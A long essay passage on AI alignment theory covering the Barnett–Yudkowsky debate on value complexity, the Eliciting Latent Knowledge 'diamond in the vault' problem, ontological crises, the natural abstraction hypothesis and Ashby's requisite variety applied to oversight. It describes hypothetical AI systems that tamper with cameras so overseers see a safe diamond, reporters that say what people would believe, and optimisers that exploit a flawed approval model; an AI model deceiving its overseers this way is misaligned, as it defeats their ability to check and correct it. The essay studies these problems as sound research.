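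Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood what the complexity of wishes was supposed to show. A system can represent human values in its predictive model, where they help it forecast what people will say or do. It can also have them among its preferences, where they determine what it tries to bring about. Yudkowsky said he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments well. The complexity matters because developers have no reliable way to put anything into a system's preferences, and something large and intricate is harder to put in than a single bit.

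He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but making them doesn't bring anyone much closer to building it. The comparison assumes that shaping preferences is the hard part, so it illustrates his view without supporting it.

Another participant explained the difference by how errors are exposed. If a system has false beliefs about chemistry or psychology, its predictions fail and reveal the error, but it can pursue a wrong goal successfully and may never be corrected. This is a good reason to expect knowledge to improve more reliably than goals. However, developers who notice a fault in a system's behaviour can also correct it in training, as Bai and colleagues did when their chatbot became too harsh.

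### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Bensinger made an earlier version of the argument in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (2013). He considered an AI system that starts simple and improves itself. Its programmers write its goal at the beginning, when they understand human values imperfectly. The system later becomes clever enough to know exactly what they meant, but it still acts on the goal they wrote.

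The programmers might add an instruction to adopt the right values once the system understands them. Bensinger answered that they would have to write this instruction in code too, before any part of the system understands what "friendliness" means.

Barnett read this as support for his own position. Bensinger's genie cares about the goal in its code and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care about the intention behind it. The trouble therefore comes from a badly specified goal, and Barnett thought language models had made it easier to specify goals well.

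He has a point that a language model learns what people mean by "friendly" before its developers train it to behave in any particular way, so they can refer to a concept it already has and don't need to define the word in code. This doesn't establish that training will make the concept govern what the system does, and Soares named this as the hard part. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Soares recalled people arguing that an AI system could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

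Barnett replied that he had explicitly rejected the view Yudkowsky attributed to him. He admitted that he might have misread some of Yudkowsky's comments and offered to correct specific examples. The disagreement about the essay continued, and in May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top saying that its point was the algorithmic complexity of human values. He wrote that this complexity affects what a superintelligence would have to want but does not limit what it could predict or understand.

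### Calling a model, or a stranger

According to one participant's summary of Barnett's position, a very short program can now point to roughly human values just by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate.

The response was that a program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to specify, and that person has a lifetime of moral experience, yet nobody would say that dialing the number solves a large part of the problem.

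Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger would lack context and be too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model could be built into the AI system and share its information. These are real advantages, but both programs are short because the distinctions are in whoever or whatever answers the call. Neither program determines the answer or makes the system act on it.

Description length helps explain why a short reference may not be enough. Another participant argued that the relevant length is that of a goal's description given what the system already knows. As a system learns more about the world, it needs fewer bits to pick out human values, but also fewer to pick out other goals. Suppose that specifying "what people value" takes 60 extra bits and "what people will praise" takes 50, and that both goals fit the training data equally well. If each extra bit halves the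 chance that training produces a goal, training is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely to produce the second goal as the first. Better knowledge might reduce the figures to 40 and 30 bits, but the ratio would be the same.

The figures are invented, and show only that a short description of the right goal is no protection if a wrong one is shorter.

Others questioned whether the line between predicting and preferring applies to language models. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 predicts human preferences rather than holds them. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on the history, thought current models do care about people's preferences. The open question for him was whether powerful systems would care robustly, without also caring about other things, and whether they would still do so under much stronger optimisation, meaning a harder search for outcomes that score well.

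### What both sides accept about the distinctions

Neither side thinks that a short text contains human values. Barnett accepts that these values are too complex to write out by hand, and concludes that an AI system should learn them. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently capable system will learn to predict people's judgments. Both therefore expect the system to hold a detailed copy of distinctions that people drew, much as the feedback model did in the experiments on general principles.

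Barnett and Yudkowsky differ over how much this helps. Barnett considers it significant progress that people can consult the copy, but he leaves open how hard it is to make a system act on it. Yudkowsky thinks the copy is in the wrong place as long as it informs the system's predictions without determining its goals. On his view, a system could correctly answer that throwing someone's mother out of a building is wrong, and then do it.

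The two also disagree about how good the copy has to be. Barnett thought it unreasonable to ask for better than human judgment, since Yudkowsky's essay placed the relevant values in an ordinary person's brain. But a model that is good enough for ordinary questions may fail when a powerful system searches for plans the model will approve. Suppose the model wrongly approves one bad plan in a million. A person who asks it about a hundred plans will probably never see the error, but a system that generates ten million bad plans will find about ten that the model approves. If bad plans do better on the system's own target, as the explosion did on distance, the system will choose one of those ten.

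## "The diamond is still in the vault": when the AI system can tell apart what people cannot

Someone with perfect standards can still approve a bad plan if its results look exactly like those of a good one. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this with a diamond in a vault. An AI system guards the vault by operating equipment, often in ways too complicated for people to follow, and the owners see only a camera feed. Their criterion is the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The owners and the system can agree completely about what these words mean, but the answer may depend on events that the camera doesn't show.

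The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video people would rate highly. It might choose a sequence that stops a thief, or one that lets the thief escape and makes the camera go on showing the diamond, because people would rate both videos highly.

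More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. Christiano and colleagues propose asking the system what happened instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because somebody has tampered with the camera, its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere. The proposal therefore adds a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer harder ones correctly.

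### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Two different reporters can get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and converts the coordinates into an answer such as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

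| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | A photograph with tape round it | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera perfectly | The diamond | **no** | **yes** | yes |

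If people leave the perfect hack out of the training data, both reporters match every label, so their answers don't lead training to favour either one. If people include it, they label it "yes" because they see the diamond. The translator is then penalised for answering correctly, and training favours the simulator.

As with the robot whose camera could not see into the bin, the problem is what the observer can distinguish. People who cannot follow the system's actions see only three different pictures in these four situations. Three pictures allow 2^3 = 8 of the 16 possible sortings, and none of the eight is correct because they all put the perfect hack in the same group as a quiet night. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes such a pair of worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen and the camera hacked, in which the human simulator must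 give the same answer.

The human simulator is as good as human judgment, which was all that Barnett asked for, and it still misses the theft.

### Labels from someone who knows what happened

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it would fail. The case must be possible but need not be likely, because they want a method that works however capable AI systems become. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

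One proposal is to get labels from someone better informed. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching the video, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the result "no", so a reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong and the translator gets it right.

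The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful person. It reasons only with human concepts, but it checks for all hundred weaknesses, so it finds number 9 and fits the operator's labels as well as the translator does. The AI system may later find an attack that uses none of those weaknesses, perhaps one that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands. The translator would report this theft, while the simulator would answer that the diamond is safe.

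AI assistants might help people do enough science to recognize the transistor attack too. But training a network to make predictions may uncover some regularities with less compute than any process that also explains them to people. Christiano and colleagues compare a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which could take far more compute to train. As long as the predictor uses regularities that people don't yet understand, a model that simulates the best-informed human will fit every label people can supply.

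### Why the translator may be the longer program

Developers could also look inside the reporters and penalise the more complex one. This seems to favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain everything a person believes about vaults, thieves and cameras, and how they reason from a video. The translator can use the predictor's reasoning and needs only to specify how the predictor represents the diamond.

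The relevant length is each reporter's conditional description length, given the predictor. The simulator's length depends almost entirely on the complexity of the human it imitates, since it takes little from the predictor beyond the video. The translator's length depends on how much the predictor's terms differ from human ones, and that difference has no obvious limit.

Christiano and colleagues imagine adding layers between human concepts and the predictor's, first rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields. Suppose, using invented figures, that the simulator takes 1,000 million bits and the translator takes 1 million plus 300 million for each layer. If the predictor already works with everyday objects, the translator is a thousand times shorter. With three layers it takes 901 million bits and is still the simpler reporter, but with four it takes 1,201 million, so a penalty on complexity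 selects the simulator.

They concede that the example is not very realistic, and that nobody could add layers forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But existing neural networks already look complicated enough that translating their workings would take a long time.

The problem remains even if the predictor is easy to describe. The laws of physics might fit on a few pages, but the word "vault" does not occur in them. If a predictor works in the terms of physics, its translator has to contain the long chains of definition that Lewis accepted.

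A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason from the video from scratch to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the predictor is very large, looking up the answer might be slow too. The translator has a lasting advantage only if the training cases include problems that are hard to solve in human terms and that the predictor has solved anyway. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset could be built, and they left the idea open.

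### When the model contains no diamond

People may be unable to tell whether the diamond is still in the vault even if they match the predictor by adopting whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model may have no variable for "diamond" or "thief", so people who used it could forecast every frame of the video without knowing how to answer the question.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described this problem for a single agent that replaces its "ontology", his term for the agent's model of its environment. In his example, an agent uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent cannot plan until something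 connects the old goal to the new model.

The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. A goal such as "the camera shows a diamond" would still apply after any change of model. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because inputs are only a proxy for what the programmers care about, and the agent may manipulate them, as the vault example illustrates.

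He proposed a translation instead. A program looks for a map between the new model's states and the old model's states that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the sensors will detect. Each new state then gets the value of the old state it maps to, or an average of the values if it maps to several.

He tried this on an agent that aims to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four cells, and then discovers that there are five. The agent's sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map from ten runs was as follows:

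| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 3 | 4 |

The agent should therefore still walk to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if the agent had been told to stand in the old second cell, the new middle cell would count as about half right, so a yes-or-no criterion would have become a matter of degree.

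The right-hand end was an easy target because the sensors detect it in both models. In the vault, the sensors give the same reading with and without the diamond, so a map would have to rely on how the two situations develop afterwards. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it covers only a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

The same difficulty arises between a person and an AI system. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the observation that people mostly care about things they can't observe directly and have to infer. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out. In statistical terms, people's values depend on latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which are not themselves observed. The diamond is a latent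 variable for its owners, who infer from a picture that it is there.

An AI system that serves the owners has to find whatever corresponds to this variable in the world or in its own model, but sometimes nothing does. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants them to be happy and would not settle for falsely believing that they are, but there are no ghosts to help. If the system adopts this person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but a better model would not include the ghosts that the person cares about.

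Diamonds do exist, but finding what corresponds to "the diamond" in a model can still take some work. Suppose a thief swaps it for a laboratory-grown copy with the same cut and the same arrangement of carbon atoms. A model that records only which kind of atom is at each point describes the vault the same way before and after the swap. The owners would say their diamond is gone. To give the same answer, a translator has to trace the original stone through earlier states of the model.

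### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A more hopeful view is that capable learners arrive at much the same categories, whatever they are made of. The predictor would then have something close to a diamond variable of its own, and the translator would be short. Wentworth called this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims:

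- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information that matters at a distance from it.
- **Human-compatibility.** People's everyday concepts are these summaries.
- **Convergence.** Many different kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same ones.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of moving atoms, but an observer needs only the angle through which it has turned to predict the rest of the gearbox. The jostling of a single atom has no predictable effect on the other gears. A human engineer and an AI system therefore both have a reason to track the angle and ignore the atom. Lewis appealed to natural properties to explain why some meanings are more eligible than others, and this hypothesis adds a practical reason for different learners to settle on the same meanings.

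*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when one agent's concepts are sure to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each variable must explain the connection between the observations so fully that, once its value is known, one observation carries no further information about the other. Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever model he uses, exactly when either observation alone is enough to work out the value of her variable.

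This condition is sufficient because, when Bob's variable is held fixed, the two observations are independent, yet Alice always works out the same value from either one. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies, so Bob's variable already determines Alice's. The condition is also necessary, because Bob can use either observation as his variable. If each choice determines Alice's variable, then she can work it out from either observation alone.

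Temperature is the standard example. Two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be determined from either one, and their remaining details are unrelated. Any agent that predicts both portions correctly and accounts for the connection between them must have the temperature somewhere in its model. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

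The vault example shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose the observations are pictures from two cameras. Each picture shows whether something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal, so if the pictures have nothing else in common, the theorem guarantees a translation of "looks like a diamond". But if a thief can leave a perfect fake, neither picture shows whether the real diamond is there, and the theorem does not guarantee a translation of "the real diamond is there". Bob's model might describe only what one camera shows. Other observations, such as a scratch test and a density measurement, could expose a glass fake and restore the guarantee, provided Alice and Bob agree about what those tests would show.

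### Objections and evidence

The result therefore depends on which observations the agents consider and how they divide them up. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's research programme, had already objected that definitions of this kind depend on an arbitrary choice of variables. For example, two particles might be a centimetre apart and either both well to the left of a mark or both well to the right. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on. But a physicist could also describe the same particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. The distance is one centimetre in both cases, so it gives no information about the side, and the side no longer meets the condition. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have agreed on how to divide the observations.

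The review's other main objection is that the theory measures information but does not account for how a mind encodes it. One variable can determine another through a function that nobody could compute in practice. For example, a cryptographic hash can determine brain data without helping anyone read them. A theorem that Bob's variable determines Alice's does not limit the length or running time of the program that converts one into the other. In the vault example, the translator could therefore exist and still score worse than the simulator under a penalty on either length or running time.

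When the review appeared, the evidence from neural networks was mixed. Different image-recognition networks often learn similar internal features. But separate training runs of the language model BERT produced models that behaved differently on later tasks, and networks trained on a type of algebra problem learned different representations even when they had the same design and received the data in the same order. According to the review, no major empirical test of the hypothesis had taken place almost two years after Wentworth announced his plan to test it.

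Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic. They cite successful merges of separately trained networks and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. They think convergence is largely the default. But networks that learn from similar human text and pictures might agree because of what people chose to write about and photograph. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence about a system that learns mainly from sensors in a vault.

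If the hypothesis holds for "diamond", a penalty on complexity might work after all, because the translator would be the short program in the invented example. Wrong labels would still be a danger, since each one favours the simulator. Convergence on "diamond" would also be little evidence of convergence on "tidy", since two people with the same kind of brain already disagree about what is tidy.

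### Later attempts to get the translator

In the Alignment Research Center's contest for solutions to the vault problem, one strategy that received an honourable mention was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is actually happening. The translator's answer changes when a thief steals the diamond behind a hacked camera, while the simulator's does not. But a sensitive reporter can still be inaccurate. One that copied people's answers in training and otherwise changed its answer with the temperature of the vault would also distinguish some worlds that look identical on camera.

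Work on language models gives some reason to think that there is knowledge to extract. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites two studies from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues found that models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and Burns and colleagues recovered information about truth from a model's unlabeled internal activity. To confirm such results, researchers need questions whose answers they can check, and they can't check whether a perfect hack has happened.

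*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a training method that addresses the difference between the translator and the simulator. Developers condition the model on a range of evaluation standards, from poor oversight to good, instead of fitting it to just one. When they use the model, they ask for the verdict of an ideal evaluator. In the vault example, the range might run from a casual observer, through one who checks for a few weaknesses, to the operator who planned the theft. The model could then learn how verdicts change as the evaluator improves, which it cannot learn from a single set of labels.

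The model still has to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator in its training data. If that evaluator knows a hundred weaknesses in the vault's security, the rules "say what happened" and "check for the hundred weaknesses" fit all the labels equally well, but they give opposite answers when an attack through the transistors exploits a weakness the evaluator doesn't know about.

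## What the cases share and where they differ

In the vault case, the owners write the question, the predictor holds the information that would answer it, and the reporter gives the answer. If the hack is perfect, nobody can overrule the reporter. The question of who supplies the distinctions could refer to writing the question, holding the information, giving the answer or overruling it, and the answer is different for each.

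### Four roles

Somebody has to choose one sorting from those available, but that choice may take very little information. An exercise in Ashby's textbook asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 printed dots, each with one of ten intensities, specifying it takes 15,000 × log₂ 10, or about 49,800 bits. If the Queen picks it from three submitted designs, she supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Both figures are right because Ashby's measure applies to the choice from a particular set, not to the resulting stamp. The tenant who asks for a "tidy" room instead of a "warm" one makes the same kind of choice as the Queen.

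Something also has to hold the information that determines the sorting. For the stamp, this is the artist's drawing, and for "tidy" it may be the tenant's memory or the robot's code. The two drawings the Queen rejected may hold as much information as the one she chose.

Computing the verdict on a particular case is a separate task, and it can be infeasible even when the rules are as short as those of chess.

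Finally, someone may have the authority to settle a dispute. If the lease lets the landlord decide what counts as tidy, he has that authority even if he never visits and the robot judges every room.

*Intelligence*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, similarly defines intelligence as the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and to choose better than chance among the things distinguished. It notes that Ashby dealt largely with the choosing. His measure gives the size of the Queen's choice but leaves out the work of the artists who made the designs different.

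Separating the roles narrows some of the disputes in the earlier cases. Barnett and Yudkowsky largely agree about what information a capable language model holds, but disagree about how much that information helps developers choose the system's goal. A reader could agree with Schauer that the word "vehicle" covers the truck on its pedestal, and with Fuller that a judge has the authority to admit it anyway.

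The same is true of the park warden and the delivery robot. Philosophers who appeal to the warden's dispositions are looking for what contains the distinctions she draws, while in Kripke's account the community has the authority to correct her. As far as these roles go, both answers could be right, although Kripke rejected the appeal to dispositions.

Other disputes remain. The tenant and the landlord want different rooms, and they would still want different rooms after agreeing on who does what.

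### Four tests

One test is to keep the text and change the interpreter. If the verdict changes, the text did not settle it, but if the verdict stays the same, either the text or information the interpreters share may explain the agreement. Two people who call a bus a vehicle both grew up among English speakers, so their agreement is no evidence that the sign contains the concept. As a control, each interpreter should also judge the same case twice, to show whether verdicts vary even when the interpreter stays the same.

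Another test is to keep the interpreter and change the text. If the verdict changes, the text has some influence, but it may only determine which ready-made sorting the interpreter uses. Replacing GULLIBLE with a different code word changes the sentence that the recipient reads, but that sentence was already in the code book. If the two texts mean the same thing and the verdict changes, the interpreter has made a mistake. If the texts differ in meaning and the verdict stays the same, either the difference doesn't matter for that case or the interpreter is ignoring the text.

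A tester can also replace a primitive term with a meaningless label, as Tobia did when he turned "vehicle" into "ailac". Suppose the tenant writes "every blorp room has a clear floor". Like "every tidy room is clear", this leaves 16 of the 256 possible sortings, so it settles 4 of the 8 bits for a reader who has never heard "blorp". The other 4 bits would have to come from what the reader knows about "tidy".

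This test measures how much a text relies on knowledge of one word, but it can't show who had that knowledge, because the label removes it for every reader at once. The test can also fail if readers guess the word's meaning from context, as they soon would from "no blorps on the grass, and lock yours when you park it."

The remaining test is to let several people object to a verdict and see whose objection changes it. If the tenant complains about a sock under the bed, the robot may fetch it today but leave another one there tomorrow. If the programmer's correction also changes tomorrow's verdict, the programmer has authority over how the robot sorts things, while the tenant's authority is limited to one room. The test doesn't show that either of them is right, and it covers only verdicts that someone has questioned.

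A person's formal authority does not always match the result of this test. In the chess game that gives *The Queen's Dilemma* its name, a person and an AI system play Black together. The person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. If the person tells the AI to put winning first, the AI may arrange the other pieces so that the queen can do little damage. The person can still make every move the rules allow, but has very little effect on the game.

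### Why the credit has no unique division

We can combine a change of text with a change of reader in one experiment. Suppose the tenant and the landlord each judge the eight rooms twice, once under the word "tidy" and once under the sentence "The floor is clear and the papers are stacked". They agree about what "clear" and "stacked" mean. For six of the rooms, all four verdicts are the same. The other two rooms both have a clear floor:

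| Text | Reader | Papers loose, bin empty | Papers stacked, bin full |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy" | Tenant | reject | accept |
| "Tidy" | Landlord | **accept** | **reject** |
| "The floor is clear and the papers are stacked" | Tenant | reject | accept |
| "The floor is clear and the papers are stacked" | Landlord | reject | accept |

Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, divides such differences into shares. If each "accept" counts as 1 and each "reject" as 0, the four scores in the room with loose papers are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The squared distances from this average add up to a total variation of 0.75.

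The two scores under "tidy" average 0.5, and the two under the longer sentence average 0. If each score equalled the average for its text, the variation would be 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the text accounts for one third of the total. The tenant's two scores average 0 and the landlord's average 0.5, so the reader accounts for another third. The last third is the interaction, which arises because the effect of the text depends on who reads it. Changing the text reverses the landlord's verdict but not the tenant's. The other room gives the same three shares.

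These shares depend on which texts the experiment compares:

| Texts compared | Share of text | Share of reader | Share of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tidy" and "The floor is clear and the papers are stacked" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "The floor is clear and the papers are stacked" and "The floor is clear and the bin is empty" | all | none | none |
| "The way you like it" and "The way the other one likes it" | none | none | all |

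In the last row, each reader knows what the other one likes. Changing either the text or the reader reverses every verdict on both rooms, but the changes go in opposite directions and cancel in the averages. An experimenter who looked only at the averages would conclude that neither the text nor the reader mattered.

The interaction between text and reader also prevents a unique division of credit between them. The tenant, reading the longer sentence, rejects the room with loose papers. If we change the text to "tidy", the tenant still rejects it. Replacing the tenant with the landlord then changes the verdict to "accept", so the reader seems to account for the whole change. If we replace the reader first, the verdict changes only once we also change the text, so the text seems to account for it all. Averaging the two orders gives each half the credit, which may be fair, but no fact about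 the room makes that division correct.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), a paper about genes and environment, that when causes interact, there is no meaningful way to assign each one a share of an event. We can count how many bricks each of two men laid, but Lewontin thought it absurd to measure their relative contributions if one mixed the mortar and the other laid the bricks. The philosopher Northcott has since extended this criticism and considers analysis of variance ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes.

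The experiments that gave one specification to several language models therefore support only the conclusion that, when two models disagree about a response, the specification did not settle the verdict for both of them. The rate of disagreement cannot be converted into the percentage of the content that came from the models.

### The seven cases by role

| Case | Chooses the sorting | Holds the information | Computes the verdict | Settles a dispute |
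|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded telegram | The sender | The code book | The recipient | The correspondents, by agreeing on an edition |
| "Everything is F" | Whoever defines F | The meaning of F | Anyone who already knows what is F | Nature for Lewis, human interests for Cohen and Callender |
| "No vehicles in the park" | The council | English speakers | A warden or judge | A court |
| A theorem statement in Lean | Its author | Lean and its library | The kernel | The kernel on proofs, mathematicians on the intended question |
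| "Do what is best for humanity" | The developer | A language model's parameters | The same model | The developer, by retraining |
| The rescue wish | The son | The son's brain | The Outcome Pump, from distance alone | Nobody, once the gas main has exploded |
| The diamond in the vault | The owners | The predictor | The reporter | Nobody, if the hack is perfect |

The text is not among the suppliers because in all seven cases it mainly conveys a choice to whatever holds the information. A longer text can hold some of the information itself, as when the council lists bicycles on its sign, but the listed words still depend on English speakers for their meaning.

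The cases differ in how well people can inspect what they choose. A merchant can look up a code word before sending it, and a mathematician can follow a Lean definition down to the axioms. The council's members speak English, so they can predict most of the verdicts of other English speakers, though they can't inspect those speakers' thinking directly. A developer has to test the language model on examples and infer how it will judge other cases.

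In both the rescue wish and the vault case, the information exists but does not get to where somebody needs it. A longer text might help the son, if he could write one that the Pump could apply, but it would not help the vault's owners, because they already mean the right thing by "the diamond is still in the vault".

### Counting only what the overseer sends

What the law of requisite variety implies for oversight depends on what counts as the overseer's contribution.

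A strict view counts only the distinctions made by the text itself. A 100-bit sentence selects among at most 2^100 ways of sorting outcomes, and anything else that determines the verdicts comes from outside the text. On this view, a short criterion provides much less oversight than it appears to, because a person who seems to be judging millions of outcomes has made one small choice.

Ashby's discussion of very large systems supports this view. Under his law, a regulator's fixed channel capacity, the amount of information it can pass on in a given time, sets an absolute limit on the regulation it can achieve. Rearranging the regulator's internal parts cannot raise that limit. An ecologist with such a limit may have to choose between controlling viral infections and bacterial ones.

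As a made-up example, suppose a reviewer gives one yes-or-no verdict every ten seconds for eight hours a day. She supplies at most 2,880 bits of information a day. If the system she oversees makes a million yes-or-no decisions a day, and no answer can be inferred from the others, her verdicts can determine fewer than 0.3% of them.

But a few bits can give a person a lot of control. With 1.58 bits, the Queen got the stamp she preferred, down to the last dot. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems involved, so the number of bits that pass from person to machine is the wrong measure of control.

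This reply works for the stamp because the Queen saw the three designs. If the artists had handed her three sealed envelopes, she would still have supplied 1.58 bits, but she would have had no control over how the stamp looked. An overseer who writes "best for humanity" without knowing how the model will interpret it is closer to this second case, though she can learn part of the model's interpretation by testing it. The strict accountant is therefore right to worry about short criteria whose verdicts the overseer cannot foresee, but a short criterion can also have very predictable verdicts.

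### Counting the shared language

A more generous count would include the language as part of the overseer's contribution. When the tenant writes "tidy", she uses a word that her community made and maintains. A customer who orders an elm table gets elm because other people can recognise it. If all this content counts as human, an overseer who writes one sentence contributes far more than 100 bits.

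Human organisations depend on something similar. Chin and colleagues note that a group never fully specifies what it wants from its members. Members fill the gap with tacit knowledge, including unwritten norms such as not embarrassing the company. A manager can give a short instruction because the employee already knows most of what it leaves out.

They also give a reason to doubt that the arrangement works for AI systems, which may lack some of this knowledge. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called a "tank" with a "Tank Day" on 18 May, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. The slogan, "Thwack it on the table", struck many people as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost his job. According to the company's internal investigation, somebody had asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan.

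People also failed in this case. Seven reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and none raised the historical association. The slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval. The case is weak evidence about what the AI tool knew, because a model may be able to explain the significance of 18 May and still not consider it when asked for a rhyme. The sources that Chin and colleagues cite for AI systems' lack of common sense date from 2014 and 2015, long before current language models.

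The case is better evidence against crediting an overseer with everything her community knows. The approvers knew Korean history, but nobody applied that knowledge to the promotion. If only the variety that a system will actually use counts towards the law of requisite variety, that knowledge contributed nothing.

The overseer learned English from other speakers, and the AI system learned it from what they wrote. If the content of English therefore counts towards the overseer's side, it also counts towards the system's, in much the same sense. This shared knowledge may make the system easier to instruct, but it gives the overseer no advantage in catching the system's mistakes.

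### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

An overseer might instead let another system hold the variety while keeping the power to select and correct that system. Telukunta and colleagues report a version of this idea from practitioners who work with AI agents, in which machines absorb the variety while people set boundaries and are responsible for the consequences.

Ashby had proposed something similar seventy years earlier in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), where he asked whether people of ordinary ability could build a machine that solves problems beyond them. He thought of solving a problem as selecting an answer, because producing candidates is easy. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, it can be written as 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read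 as binary digits, that sequence appears more than 100,000 times a second. A child who doodles may also produce the equation, along with any number of false ones, and becomes a mathematician by learning to stop producing the false ones.

One objection is that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, so it can do no more than the designer. Ashby compared this with an argument that medieval engineers might have made, that no machine worked by a man could do more work than the man put in. A stoker now keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. His muscles supply only the energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal supplies the rest. Both stages conserve energy.

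Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. In another of Ashby's examples, a man chooses Green over Brown, the only other plumber he is considering, which is a 1-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, a 15.6-bit choice. Both selected the same plumber, but from different sets.

Ashby hoped to use this method on social and economic problems. Under his sample criterion, society must be organised so that it is stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a minimum family income above £500 a year. People select these conditions from the possible ones, and the machine then has to choose among all the ways to organise the society.

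Ashby had already built a small machine, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It had four needles, and whenever they were not stable at the centre, a controlling part kept changing the machine's internal settings until they were. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers without working out which ones would succeed.

In his textbook, Ashby is frank about where the extra selection comes from. A crane's designer knows that it doesn't really amplify the operator's strength, because coal or oil supplies the power. Someone unloading a ship can still treat it as an amplifier, and Ashby wrote that "both points of view are right".

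He also worked out an example for regulation. A water bath that needs 100 corrections a day needs 36,500 a year, each a one-bit choice between heating and cooling. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the maker gets about 36 times as much selection in a year as he put in. The extra information comes from the bath, whose temperature the thermostat detects directly, so the maker doesn't have to pass on each reading. Similarly, twenty men who could never adjust the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand might be able to maintain air conditioners that do it.

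This is a good answer to the simplest argument from requisite variety. The 0.3% figure applies to a reviewer who has to decide each case herself, but not to someone who chooses and maintains a system that decides the cases, as long as the system gets the information it needs from elsewhere.

### The limit on selection

Whoever or whatever makes the choices, the total selection cannot exceed the sum of its stages. Identifying a single card in a pack of 52 takes about 5.7 bits, so a 2-bit choice followed by a 3-bit choice leaves about 0.7 bits still to be selected. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby applied the same limit to people and computers. Neither can select appropriately, to a degree better than chance, without receiving and processing information.

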